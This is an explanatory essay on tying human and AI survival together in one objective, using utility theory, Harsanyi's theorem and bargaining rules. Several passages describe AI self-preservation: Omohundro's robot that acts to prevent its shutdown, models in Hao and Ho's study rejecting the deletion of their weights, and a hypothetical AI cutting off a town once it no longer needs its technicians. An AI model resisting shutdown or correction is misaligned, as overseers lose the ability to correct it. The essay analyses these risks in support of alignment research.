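# Can the survival of humanity and of advanced AI be tied together in one utility function?

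## What it would mean to link two survivals in one objective

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. Much of the work on it treats an AI's interest in its own survival as a hazard, because a system with a reason to keep running also has a reason to resist correction. Some writers hope to put that interest to use. If an advanced AI did well only when humanity did well, looking after itself would mean looking after people too. The tie could come from *care*, meaning that the AI values human welfare for its own sake. Or it could come from *dependence*, meaning that the AI needs something humans supply, such as labour, chips or repairs, and so has a reason to keep them alive even if it does not care about them.

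Dependence is the older idea. In June 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler, under the name Cellarius, published *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter in the New Zealand newspaper The Press. Butler predicted that machines would one day rule the earth and that people would stand to them as horses and dogs stand to people. He reasoned that the machines "will treat us kindly" because they need humans to build, feed and mend them. He also saw that this might stop being true once machines could reproduce without help. Butler thought that day remote but possible, and noted that people were themselves working towards it. Although he expected kind treatment, he ended the letter by calling for every machine to be destroyed immediately.

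Butler assumed that machines would have an interest in continuing to exist. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave a reason why they might in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). In a talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro described a robot that plays chess and has not been given a wish to live. The robot can't play chess while it is off, so it gives a very low score to any action that lets someone turn it off, and a sufficiently capable robot will act to prevent that. Almost any goal that takes time to achieve gives an AI a reason to stay in operation, as a means to the goal. Omohundro calls such tendencies "drives" and says that they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", which makes self-preservation a default that designers might override.

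Both kinds of tie have advocates today. The economics writer Noah Smith thinks most people may keep well-paid jobs even if AI outdoes them at every task, because the supply of AI is limited. His one exception is that if energy converts readily into computing power, it could be profitable to starve people to make more AI. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton puts his hope in care, arguing that AI will replace people unless it cares for them as a mother cares for her baby. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) collects these views and uses a bargaining model to argue that dependence cannot substitute for care for long. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) takes Butler's sentence as its epigraph and answers that dependence can favour AI that benefits people, but only if people direct their help to those systems, and that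 the effect may fade as AI grows more autonomous.

Other proposals try to build the tie into the AI. Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, want AI to have empathy, and want humans and AI to shape values together. Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, proposes making human wellbeing part of the AI's own interest. Large laboratories are interested too. A Google DeepMind paper, *Solipsistic superintelligence is unlikely to be cooperative* (2026), opens by stating that AI's central challenge is shifting "from capability to coexistence".

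### Utility, and why two utilities do not simply add

The language for stating such a tie exactly comes from economics. A *utility function* is a rule that gives each outcome a number, so that one can describe an agent's choices as seeking the highest expected number. "Expected" means averaged over what might happen, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

EU(act) = Σ P(outcome, given the act) × U(outcome)

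*Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates this with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Being dry but carrying an umbrella has utility 5, being wet has 0, and being dry with free hands has 10. Taking the umbrella gives 5 for certain, while leaving it gives 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the order of the outcomes is the same, but leaving the umbrella gives 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4 and taking it gives 4, so the walker should leave it. The choice therefore depends on the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes, not just their order.

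The zero point and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, so multiplying all of the walker's utilities by ten, or adding seven to each, changes none of the walker's choices. This is harmless with one agent, but it makes two agents' utilities hard to compare. If utility measures only what an agent prefers, then Alice's numbers come from her preferences and Bob's from his, and nothing makes a 10 for Alice equal to a 10 for Bob.

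Suppose a designer wants an AI to maximise the sum of human utility and its own. Plan A gives humans 6 and the AI 3; plan B gives humans 2 and the AI 5. The sums are 9 and 7, so the AI picks plan A. If the designer multiplied the AI's utilities by ten, the sums would be 36 and 52, and the AI would pick plan B, even though the rescaled utilities represent the same preferences. Adding the two utilities requires an exchange rate between them, and utility theory does not supply one. Mohseni accepts that his own model has the same limit, since a care weight of 0.9 has meaning only relative to a choice of units. The problem also arises within "human utility", which combines the utilities of billions of people with different preferences.

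Utility need not be selfish. A parent may prefer to die rather than let a child die, and that preference is consistent with expected utility theory. So an AI's utility function can consistently include human welfare. An AI's utility is therefore also distinct from how well the AI fares, since its utility function could assign the highest value to an outcome in which the AI no longer exists.

### Survival, welfare and what counts as "the AI"

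*Welfare* is how well a party fares. A party must survive to fare well, but it can survive and fare badly. Butler's comparison with livestock shows how far survival and welfare can differ. Sheep are numerous and safe from extinction because people eat them. An objective that counted only living humans would give secure captivity the highest score. Mohseni applies a stricter test, whether humans end up better off than they were before AI. An arrangement can fail this test of welfare even if everyone stays alive.

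The distinction applies to AI systems too. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. Weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine how a model responds. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 under this policy on January 5, 2026, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. A model's weights can therefore outlast the service built on them. Whether a model has any welfare that retirement could affect is a separate question, and Anthropic lists model welfare as the most speculative of its reasons for the policy.

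It is also unclear what has to survive for "the AI" to survive. Hendrycks asks whether an AI that starts a thousand copies of itself for one job and then shuts down 999 has killed 999 workers or closed redundant browser tabs. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that a user talks to a virtual entity that belongs to one thread of conversation and its memory, not to the abstract model or the hardware.

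What a model takes "I" to refer to can change what it chooses. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) used short dialogues to train separate versions of five open-weight models to identify with their weights, the running process, the whole family of related models, the goal they pursue, or their preferences. The dialogues expressed no wishes or intentions. Hao and Ho then showed each version a maintainer's plan to end one of these things permanently. Versions that identified with their weights rejected the deletion of those weights 45 percentage points more often than models without this training. The increase was 52 points for the running process, 27 for the family, 24 for preferences and only 8 for the goal. Resistance to losing the things a version did not identify with mostly stayed flat or fell.

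In a further test, the maintainer would shut the model down and delete its weights, but an identical deployment elsewhere would take over its work. The versions that identified with their weights approved this 74% of the time, compared with 18% when the substitute was an unrelated model. The versions that identified with the running process approved only 11% of the time, even when the substitute was identical. The models had no tools and chose among written options, so the results are evidence of their stated preferences, not of what they would do.

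The strength of a tie that works through the AI's survival could depend on what the AI counts as surviving. If a data centre would stop within a month without human upkeep, an AI that identifies with the running process would not survive the shutdown. An AI that identifies with its weights would lose little if a copy remained on a disk somewhere and something would one day run it. An AI that cares only about its goal would lose nothing if another system pursued it equally well. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), Omohundro grants that copies make the loss of any one of them less serious, but he expects each copy to keep protecting itself because it can be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of anyone else's.

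### What happens when the need ends

An AI that cares about people and one that only depends on them can behave the same way for years and then start to behave differently. Suppose an AI runs a data centre with the help of technicians from a nearby town. It also controls the region's electricity and decides each year whether to leave the town its share. Supplying the town reduces the AI's own output by 10 units. The technicians' work adds 30 units, but they stop working if the town loses power. Cutting the town off is therefore worth 0 to the AI, and supplying it is worth 30 − 10 = 20. A second AI is in the same position but also values the town's welfare for its own sake, at 25 units.

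| Stage | Work adds | Power costs | Supplying the town, dependence only | Supplying the town, with care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technicians needed | 30 | 10 | +20, supplies | +45, supplies |
| Robots do the repairs | 0 | 10 | −10, cuts off | +15, supplies |
| The AI finds better uses for power | 0 | 40 | −40, cuts off | −15, cuts off |

In the top row, nobody in the town could tell the two AIs apart, because both keep the lights on and a long record of good treatment would be consistent with either. Once robots take over the repairs, the AI without care cuts the town off, though its values have not changed. Similarly, the United States lost most of its horses and mules once tractors and motor vehicles had replaced them, as Mohseni notes. He classifies relationships by asking whether both sides would still benefit if the AI's care were set to zero. If they would, the relationship is an *exchange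 mutualism*; if both sides benefit only because of care, it is a *care mutualism*.

A promise does not easily turn an AI's temporary need for humans into lasting care for them. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes a hypothetical AI that values only paperclips and expects its programmers to turn it off. The AI considers promising to give weight to their welfare, but it can foresee that, with the same utility function, it would break the promise once it no longer had reason to fear them. To ensure that it kept the promise, it would have to change its utility function to include their welfare.

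Care is more durable than dependence. Omohundro argues that an AI will protect its utility function from change, because a future self with other goals would stop serving its present ones. An AI that values human welfare would therefore have a reason to keep valuing it. But if its designers have described human welfare wrongly, the AI would have the same reason to protect the mistake. The bottom row of the table also shows that a large enough gain elsewhere can still outweigh a fixed amount of care.

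### The argument in steps

Put generally, the hope rests on a short argument:

1. The AI chooses the actions that give it the highest expected utility.
2. The AI's utility falls if humanity fares badly.
3. So the AI protects humanity.

Care and dependence are both ways of securing premise 2. With care, the designer writes human welfare into the utility function, so the premise holds by construction if what the designer wrote really is human welfare. Dependence needs two further claims. The first, which Omohundro's argument addresses, is that the AI loses much of what it values if it stops running. The second is that it will stop running, or run worse, without people. This second claim depends on robots and supply chains, so it can become false without any change in the AI. Even while it is true, dependence covers only the people whose work the AI needs, such as technicians but not their retired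 parents, and only as much of their welfare as the work requires, such as their health but not their freedom.

Neither kind of tie supports premise 1, which needs its own defence. Omohundro argues that an agent wastes resources when its choices depart from expected utility maximisation. For example, an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles and pay for every leg, and other agents can exploit it. An AI able to rewrite itself would have a reason to remove such flaws. This is a prediction about where self-improving systems end up, and a system could be powerful while still falling well short of maximising expected utility.

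The conclusion does not follow even if both premises are granted. Suppose an AI loses 25 units of utility when a town loses power but gains 40 from using the electricity itself. If it maximises utility, it will take the electricity. Premise 2 would have to be strengthened so that the AI's utility falls by more than it could gain from any course of action that leaves humanity badly off. Working out how much more weight this requires means comparing the sizes of two terms that have no common unit.

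## One objective that combines human and AI utility

The most direct way to tie two parties together is to build a machine that maximises a function of both their utilities. The designer must choose the form of the function and each party's weight. Economists have studied this problem since the 1950s for cases where both parties are people. Their best-known result largely settles the form but leaves the weights open.

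### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, argued that a group's utility function has to be a weighted sum of its members' utility functions if three conditions hold:

1. Expected utility describes each member's preferences over gambles.
2. Expected utility also describes the group's ranking of gambles.
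3. Whenever every member is indifferent between two gambles, the group's ranking puts them level. Economists call this *Pareto indifference*.

For a group made up of humanity and an AI, the result is

U = c + w_H × U_H + w_AI × U_AI

where c is a constant and the two w's are weights. Harsanyi's own proof contained a mistake, as *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) notes, but later writers supplied sound ones.

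The proof starts from Pareto indifference, which means that the joint score of a gamble can depend only on the utility humans expect from it and the utility the AI expects from it. In a coin flip between two outcomes, each party's expected utility is halfway between its utilities for the two outcomes. The joint score is also an expected utility, so it must be halfway between the joint scores of the two outcomes. Other odds give the corresponding weighted average. A function that always averages in this way is linear, so the joint score must be a weighted sum of the human and AI utilities plus a constant.

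Pareto indifference alone allows negative weights. In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, Pitis (2023) keeps this weak condition so that an aggregate can go against the wishes of, say, a sociopath. To guarantee that every weight is positive, one must also assume that a gamble is better overall if somebody prefers it and nobody prefers the alternative.

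These conditions don't fix the size of the weights. A machine that gives humans a weight of 0.99 meets them, and so does one that gives humans 0.01. The philosopher Hilary Greaves accepts in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that the theorem supports at most a weighted form of utilitarianism. Some writers get equal weights by adding a further condition. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) describes a version in which the social ranking treats all users symmetrically, and uses it to justify training a language model on the plain sum of its users' utilities. Symmetry is a modest assumption among the users of a chatbot, but it is the point in dispute between humanity and an AI, because a designer who assumes it has already decided that the AI's interests count as much as people's.

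A separate objection, from the economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark, is that the utilities in Harsanyi's theorem need not measure how well anyone fares, because they come from choices between gambles. A sum of them therefore need not be a sum of welfare. Greaves replies that words like "well-being" had no precise numerical meaning that Harsanyi could have got wrong, and that he was entitled to give them one. That defence is harder to extend to an AI, which could have a utility function without having any welfare.

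The case for using a weighted sum anyway is that the alternatives can lead to choices that everyone likes less. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the theorem to an AI built to serve all of humanity. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer.) The post argues that if such an AI maximises anything other than a weighted sum, there will be some pair of options where everyone prefers one and the AI picks the other. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that slight violations of the Pareto condition still leave something close to a weighted sum. The theorem also assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities and that the population is fixed. These assumptions matter more for humans and AI, and neither is likely to hold.

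### Sum, product and minimum

Suppose each party's utility is 1 if it survives and 0 if it does not, so its expected utility is its chance of survival. Plan A gives humans a 0.9 chance and the AI a 0.5 chance. Plan B gives humans a 0.6 chance and the AI a 0.8 chance.

| Rule | Plan A | Plan B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, equal weights | 1.4 | 1.4 | Either |
| Product | 0.45 | 0.48 | B |
| Minimum | 0.5 | 0.6 | B |
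| Human survival first | 0.9 | 0.6 | A |

With equal weights, plan A, which carries a 10% risk of human extinction, has the same weighted sum as plan B, which carries a 40% risk. The choice between them depends entirely on the weights, since plan A scores higher if humans get more than half the weight and plan B scores higher if they get less.

The product looks more promising, because it is zero whenever either chance is zero. One forum post proposes a "Mutual Survival Invariant" on these lines, under which an AI's own prospects fall towards zero if it fails to keep humanity intact. The author has not published the mathematics, and the post's estimates of the reduction in extinction risk came from two chatbots. The idea is still worth testing, but the table shows a problem with it. Short of reducing either chance to zero, an AI that maximised the product would trade one against the other,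 giving more weight to the lower one. Starting from plan A, it would accept a loss of up to about 1.8 percentage points in the human chance of survival for each point added to its own.

The minimum is harsher still. Under plan A the AI has the lower chance of survival, so humanity's chance doesn't affect the score unless it falls below the AI's. A plan with chances of 0.52 for humans and 0.51 for the AI would beat plan A, although it raises the AI's chance by only one percentage point and lowers humanity's by 38. The philosopher John Rawls made the minimum famous as a rule for protecting the worst-off members of a society, but here the worst-off party is the AI.

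One technical advantage of the product is that it needs no exchange rate between the two scales. If the designer multiplies the AI's utilities by ten, both products rise tenfold and plan B still scores higher. The designer does have to choose a zero point for each scale, and that choice can change the result. Adding 1 to each of the AI's utilities doesn't change the AI's own preferences, but the products become 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35 for plan A and 0.6 × 1.8 = 1.08 for plan B, which favours plan A. Bargaining theory, where the product comes from, sets each party's zero at what it would have without a deal.

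It also matters whether the designer multiplies the chances of survival or the outcomes. If outcomes are multiplied, the AI scores 1 for a future in which both parties survive and 0 for every other future. Its expected score is then the probability that both survive, which equals the product of the two chances only if the two survivals are independent. If they are not, that probability could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.5 under plan A and from 0.4 to 0.6 under plan B, so the table is not enough to determine which plan scores higher.

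Scoring outcomes in this way is the purest form of the tie, and it conflicts with Harsanyi's theorem. Consider two gambles:

- **Shared fate.** Both parties survive with probability 0.45, and otherwise neither does.
- **Opposite fates.** A fair coin decides whether only humans survive or only the AI does.

Under shared fate each party has a 0.45 chance of surviving, and under opposite fates each has a 0.5 chance. If each cares only about its own survival, both prefer opposite fates. An AI that scores only joint survival picks shared fate, because the chance that both survive is 0.45 under shared fate and 0 under opposite fates. It therefore lowers humanity's chance of surviving. A weighted sum of the two utilities never picks an option that both parties like less, but only because it doesn't tie their survival together. It gives the AI's survival the same value whether or not any humans are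 left. So as long as each party's utility covers only its own survival, a designer cannot both respect the parties' shared preferences over gambles and make one party's survival worthless without the other's.

Multiplying the chances themselves avoids choosing an option that is worse for both parties, since 0.5 × 0.5 is greater than 0.45 × 0.45. But the AI then no longer maximises expected utility. An expected-utility maximiser that values two outcomes equally must value any gamble between them the same. Here, "only humans survive" and "only the AI survives" each score 1 × 0 = 0, yet a coin flip between them scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Pitis makes the general point that when curved functions of the parties' utilities are added up, those utilities and the total cannot both be treated as expected utilities.

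Some people would accept that drawback for the sake of fairness. A commenter on the post about CEV imagines one agent that wants the universe turned into paperclips and another that wants staples, each with a 30% chance of winning a war. Both would rather have an AI flip a coin than fight. But an AI that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities has no reason to prefer the coin flip to giving the universe to one of them.

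### Ranking human survival first

All of these forms allow some human survival to be traded away if the AI gains enough. A designer could rule out such trades by ranking human survival first and letting the AI's survival decide only between plans that are equal for humans. Such rules are called *lexicographic*, because a dictionary sorts words by their first letter, then by their second. An AI that follows such a rule picks plan A.

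The rule would also rank a plan that gave humans a 0.901 chance of survival and the AI none above plan A. Two realistic plans will almost never give humans exactly the same chance of survival, so the AI's own survival would almost never affect a decision. The rule protects people by dropping the AI's interest, so it does not link the two.

A single utility function cannot express the lexicographic rule, under which no gain for the AI can outweigh a loss for humans, however small. Even if the function gives human survival a weight of a million, a big enough gain for the AI outweighs a small enough loss for humans. The rule breaks the continuity axiom of expected utility theory, which requires that a small enough chance of something worse can be worth taking.

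A tolerance would make the rule more practical. If the AI treated human chances within one percentage point as equal, it would keep plan A and not sacrifice itself for a gain of 0.001. But if the tolerance applies to each decision separately, small losses can add up. Thirty successive choices that each lower human chances by just under a point can take them from plan A's 0.9 to about 0.6 without breaking the rule. The tolerance would have to apply to the AI's whole course of action.

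A designer can instead keep the sum and add a floor on human survival. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) works out how to maximise total welfare subject to limits on the harm done to any individual or group, and tests such rules on people's preferences about kidney allocation, food donations and trolley problems. With a floor of 0.85 on human survival, only plan A qualifies. With a floor of 0.55, both plans qualify and the floor doesn't affect the choice. Above the floor, the AI still trades human utility against AI utility at the rate the weights imply. A floor also works only if some plan meets it, and nobody can guarantee that in advance.

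### When the parties disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem assumes shared probabilities. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, the computer scientist Andrew Critch (2017) dropped this assumption and considered two parties with different beliefs who build one machine to act for both. He had in mind nations that might otherwise race to build rival systems. Critch and Russell (2017) revise the result in *Servant of Many Masters*. The goal in both papers is a policy that is *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that no change could benefit one party without harming the other, where each party judges benefit and harm by its own beliefs.

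In their example, Alice and Bob each get utility 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the colour. If their robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer the second policy, which is in effect a bet on the colour.

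No fixed weights can produce that bet. If Alice's weight is r and Bob's is 1 − r, giving Alice the whole cake scores 30r, giving Bob the whole cake scores 30(1 − r), and splitting it scores 20. For any r between 1/3 and 2/3, the robot always splits the cake. Below 1/3 it always gives Bob the whole cake, and above 2/3 it always gives Alice the whole cake. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3 two of the options tie, but Critch and Russell show that no way of breaking the tie gets both of them to 27.

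The method that works is to multiply each party's weight by the probability that party had given to what the machine has observed. The machine also has to use each party's own beliefs when it estimates how well an action serves that party. Suppose two parties start with equal weights, and the machine observes something to which one had given probability 0.2 and the other 0.8. The weights become 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, or 0.2 and 0.8 once rescaled to add up to 1. The arithmetic is the same as in Bayes' rule for updating beliefs, but here it changes how much each party's interests count.

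Critch's parties are people, companies or states, and neither paper makes an AI one of them. If one party were humanity and the other an AI that forecasts better, the human weight would shrink with almost every observation. After five independent observations like the one above, it would be about 0.001. The forecasts need not be about anything that matters to people, just as the colour of the cake doesn't matter to Alice, so an AI that was better at predicting its own sensor readings would gain a larger say over human survival.

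The theorem does not imply that people should sign such an agreement. It assumes that each party knows what the other believes and still disagrees. People who knew that the AI forecast better would have reason to adopt its probabilities before signing, and once both sides hold the same beliefs, the weights stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's sum. Pitis recommends working towards shared probabilities for the related reason that a machine with better information than the people it serves will serve them less well if it plans using their mistaken beliefs. But people who adopt all of an AI's probabilities lose their independent check on its claims, including the claim that a given plan is safe for them. That check matters most when the AI also stands to gain from the answer.

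Even people who sign the contract may later become unhappy with it. Critch and Russell add the condition that the parties must still be willing to uphold the contract after its bets have been settled. If humanity loses such a bet, it could permanently lose influence.

### When the parties value the future differently

Weights can also change over time when two parties agree on all the facts but one is more patient. Economists measure patience with a *discount factor*, the fraction of its value that a benefit keeps when it is delayed by one period. Pitis describes an agent that adds up two objectives, play and work. A day of play is worth 0.5 and has a discount factor of 0.5, so tomorrow's play counts for half as much as today's. A day of work is worth 0.3 and has a discount factor of 0.9.

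| Plan | Total value today |
|---|---|
| Play for ever | 1.00 |
| Work for ever | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work for ever | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work for ever | 3.18 |

The agent plays today and plans to start work tomorrow. Tomorrow it faces the same table, so it plays again. Because it chooses the plan that looks best each day, it ends up playing every day, which is the worst plan.

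Pitis proves that this problem is general. If the parties' discount factors can differ, no fixed way of combining their preferences satisfies the expected utility axioms and Pareto indifference while also keeping the agent from reversing its own plans. The solution is to multiply each party's weight by its discount factor at every step, so that the weights depend on history. After one day of play, the weight on play falls to 0.5 and the weight on work to 0.9. Playing again before working then scores 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.68, while working from now on scores 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, so the agent works.

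This kind of consistency favours whoever is more patient. Suppose humanity and an AI start with equal weights and have yearly discount factors of 0.97 and 0.99. After a century, humanity's share of the total weight is about 0.12. The people alive at the start lose little by their own reckoning, because they discounted the distant future anyway, but the people alive a century later would see it differently. Pitis thinks later generations should not have to carry out their ancestors' preferences, and proposes blending the accumulated weights with fresh ones at each step so that the first generation's influence gradually fades. This makes the machine less than perfectly consistent, but that seems worth accepting in a joint objective meant to protect humanity over the long run, since people's weight would otherwise shrink towards zero because of earlier generations' impatience.

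### Copies and very intense welfare

The theorem's other assumption, a fixed population, fails as soon as someone can copy an AI. Suppose a machine adds the survival chances of humanity and of N identical AIs that survive or perish together. Plan A scores 0.9 + 0.5N and plan B scores 0.6 + 0.8N. The plans tie when there is one AI, but plan B wins by about 300 when there are a thousand. To keep plan A ahead, the weight on humanity would have to be more than N times the weight on each copy, so a weight that protects people today can become too small once someone buys enough chips to run more copies. The post on CEV notes that an aggregate over a changing population gives everyone, possibly including the AI itself, an incentive to create, destroy or alter members to change the total in their favor.

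Numbers are only one of the ways in which AI could dominate a total. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, use the name "super-beneficiary" for a being that turns resources into welfare far more efficiently than a human can. The idea goes back to the philosopher Robert Nozick, who in 1974 imagined a "utility monster" that gains so much from everyone else's sacrifice that utilitarianism would seem to demand it. Shulman and Bostrom describe several routes by which digital minds, if they are capable of welfare at all, might reach that position:

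- They could be cheap to run. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would buy 120 times as much life.
- They could think thousands of times faster than people, and so fit thousands of years of experience into one calendar year.
- Their pleasures could be more intense. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing and no single meal adds nearly as much, so evolution may have made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures. Designers would not face that constraint.
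- If welfare consists in getting what one wants, designers could build minds that want only something trivial, such as the existence of at least fourteen stars.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that this list fails to distinguish one being whose claim outweighs a human's from a crowd of ordinary beings whose claims outweigh a human's only collectively. The two cases need different remedies from a designer. Putting every being's utility on the same scale from 0 to 1 stops a single being with very large utilities from dominating, but does nothing about copies. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that whoever makes copies of themselves might have to share one vote among them, which stops the copies from multiplying political influence but doesn't address intense welfare. Hendrycks's answer to copying uses the Shapley value, a formula from game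 theory for dividing a joint result among contributors.

The form of the joint objective matters here as well. Imagine a fixed stock of resources from which AIs as a group get a thousand times as much welfare per unit as humans do, with welfare proportional to resources. A machine that maximises the unweighted sum gives humans nothing. One that maximises the product of the two groups' welfare splits the stock in half, however efficient the AIs are. One that maximises the minimum gives humans 99.9%, because they need that much to match the AIs' welfare. Humans therefore do far better under the product and the minimum than under the sum, although in the earlier example those two objectives led to the worse plan for humans. Both favour whichever party is doing worse, which here is humanity. This advantage depends on counting all AIs as one party. If the designer entered 999 AIs as separate factors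 in the product and humanity as one, humanity's share would fall to a thousandth.

A designer can also keep the sum but give the AI's utility a smaller weight, as a commenter on the CEV post suggests doing with a utility monster. Harsanyi's theorem allows this because it doesn't specify the weights. The symmetry condition rules it out by requiring equal weights, which make the sum look fair but also let the AI's utility dominate it.

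### Whether an impartial total favours replacing people

Many moral philosophers would object to giving the AI's welfare less weight just because it is an AI. Shulman and Bostrom propose that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. They write that if a joint objective adds up welfare on that basis and super-beneficiaries exist, the simple utilitarian answer is to transfer all resources to them and "let humanity perish if we are no longer instrumentally useful". They present this as an implication of one theory and do not recommend it.

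AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) treats the implication as a present danger. The essay argues that people sympathetic to total utilitarianism hold influential posts at AI companies, and that some of them would risk human extinction for a future full of happy AIs. It cites an estimate by Critch, based on his impression rather than a survey, that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they expect AI to be morally superior. The essay acknowledges that perhaps none of the people it names endorse extinction. Its more careful claim is that they might give human survival too little weight in a gamble, as an unweighted sum of human and AI utility would.

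Defenders of adding up human and AI welfare impartially reply that AIs might not be conscious, or might suffer more than they enjoy. They also point out that an AI that escaped human control would pursue whatever goal it happened to have, and would have no particular reason to fill the universe with happiness. Finally, they argue that a theory is not false just because the people judging it dislike its conclusion, since slave owners would have disliked what impartiality implied about slavery.

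Doubt about whether AIs are conscious is a weaker reason to favour humans than it may seem, because expected utility multiplies the size of a benefit by its probability. If AIs get 120 times as much life as humans from each unit of energy, and each month of it is as good as a human month, a 1% chance that they have welfare is enough to favour them. Only a serious chance that their lives would be bad would reverse this result. A better argument for keeping humans alive is that extinction is irreversible, whereas a surviving humanity could still fill the universe with AIs later if that turned out to be a good idea. This gives a utilitarian strong grounds to keep people alive while the question is open, but none once it has been answered in the AIs' favour.

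Others reject the impartial total. Some philosophers hold that morality is about making existing people happy, not about creating more happy people, so we have no duty to create super-beneficiaries. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the strict version of this view also removes any duty to protect future generations from climate change. The view also gives little reason to favour humans once the AIs exist, because it then applies to them too. Another way to favour humans is to show special concern for one's own community, as most states do when they spend more on citizens than on poorer foreigners. But AIs that work as a community's advisers and assistants may belong to it more closely than strangers on the other side of the world do.

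Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise. If super-beneficiaries got 99.99% of resources and humans got 0.01%, a total utilitarian would consider the result almost as good as giving the AIs everything. They think humans might find it more than 90% as good as having everything themselves, because digital minds could make the economy so much larger than today's. The AI Frontiers essay likens the human share to life in a terrarium, and objects that nobody can control the outcome finely enough to guarantee it. The compromise also doesn't settle whether a secure human future or a near-maximal total should come first when only one is possible.

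Maximising the unweighted sum of human and AI welfare would not preserve the bargain. If a super-beneficiary could make even slightly better use of the last 0.01% of resources, an AI maximising total welfare would give it that share too. Humans would need a guaranteed minimum, or an AI that wanted them to have their share. Shulman and Bostrom consider the second option, creating a large majority of digital minds that want to uphold the arrangement, and ask whether it would be wrong to engineer their preferences so that they consent.

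## Two agents that each value the other's welfare

An AI that wanted people to keep their share would not need a joint objective. Humanity and the AI could each have a utility function of their own, with the other's utility as one of the things it values. Economists describe families in this way, since parents tend to be happier when their children are happy. In symbols:

U_H = h + a × U_A

U_A = m + b × U_H

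Here h is the utility humans get from their own goods, such as food and health, and m is the utility the AI gets from its own, such as computing power. The weight a measures how much humans care about the AI's utility, and b measures how much the AI cares about humans' utility. (Mohseni's bargaining model has a similar weight, α.) The weights don't specify the mechanism that makes one agent care about the other. In some simulated agents, for instance, a partner's distress directly affects the agent's own internal state.

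The definitions look circular, because each utility depends on the other. Simon, Saari and Keller (2020), in *Interdependent Altruistic Preference Models*, show that one can usually resolve the circle. Here it takes three steps, starting by putting the second equation into the first:

1. U_H = h + a × (m + b × U_H)
2. U_H − ab × U_H = h + a × m
3. U_H = (h + a × m) / (1 − ab)

The same steps give U_A = (m + b × h) / (1 − ab).

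Suppose a is 0.2, b is 0.5, and each party gets 10 from its own goods. Then 1 − ab is 0.9, so U_H is 12 / 0.9, or about 13.3, and U_A is 15 / 0.9, or about 16.7. Bergstrom (1995), in *A Survey of Theories of the Family*, describes how two parties could arrive at such numbers. Each observes the other's happiness with a delay and adjusts its own:

| Round | U_H | U_A |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 |
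| 1 | 12 | 15 |
| 2 | 13 | 16 |
| 3 | 13.2 | 16.5 |
| Limit | 13.3 | 16.7 |

Every two rounds, the distance still to go shrinks to a tenth of what it was, because ab is 0.1.

### When care feeds on itself

If ab is 1 or more, the adjustments never settle. Suppose both weights are 1. Then human utility must exceed the AI's by h, and the AI's must exceed human utility by m, which is impossible if both parties have any goods of their own. Ray and Vohra (2020), in *Games of Love and Hate*, take this example from the economist David Pearce, along with one in which both weights are 2. The second example has a solution, U_H = −(h + 2m) / 3, but it implies that more food for humans makes both parties worse off. Pearce explained that this solution isn't believable because if one party loses a unit of its own good, its utility falls by 1, the other's falls by 2 in sympathy, the first party's then falls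 by another 4, and the losses keep growing without end.

Only the product of the weights, ab, matters for this. An AI could give human utility a weight (b) of 4, as long as humans gave the AI's utility a weight (a) below 0.25. The missing exchange rate between the two utilities doesn't affect the product, because multiplying the AI's utilities by ten makes b ten times larger and a ten times smaller.

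If each party resents the other's success, both weights are negative, so their product is positive and must again be below 1. If one party is caring and the other hostile, the product is negative and the equations always have a solution. But Heifetz, Minelli and Polemarchakis (2023), in *Affective interdependence and welfare*, show that when the product is below −1, a small misjudgement of the other party's utility grows with each reassessment.

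If the weight each agent puts on the other's welfare varies, the same circumstances can allow two solutions for their utilities. Ray and Vohra give the example of two people who each have a utility equal to the square root of the other's. Both could be at 0 or both at 1, so a loving couple could be stuck in either shared misery or shared happiness.

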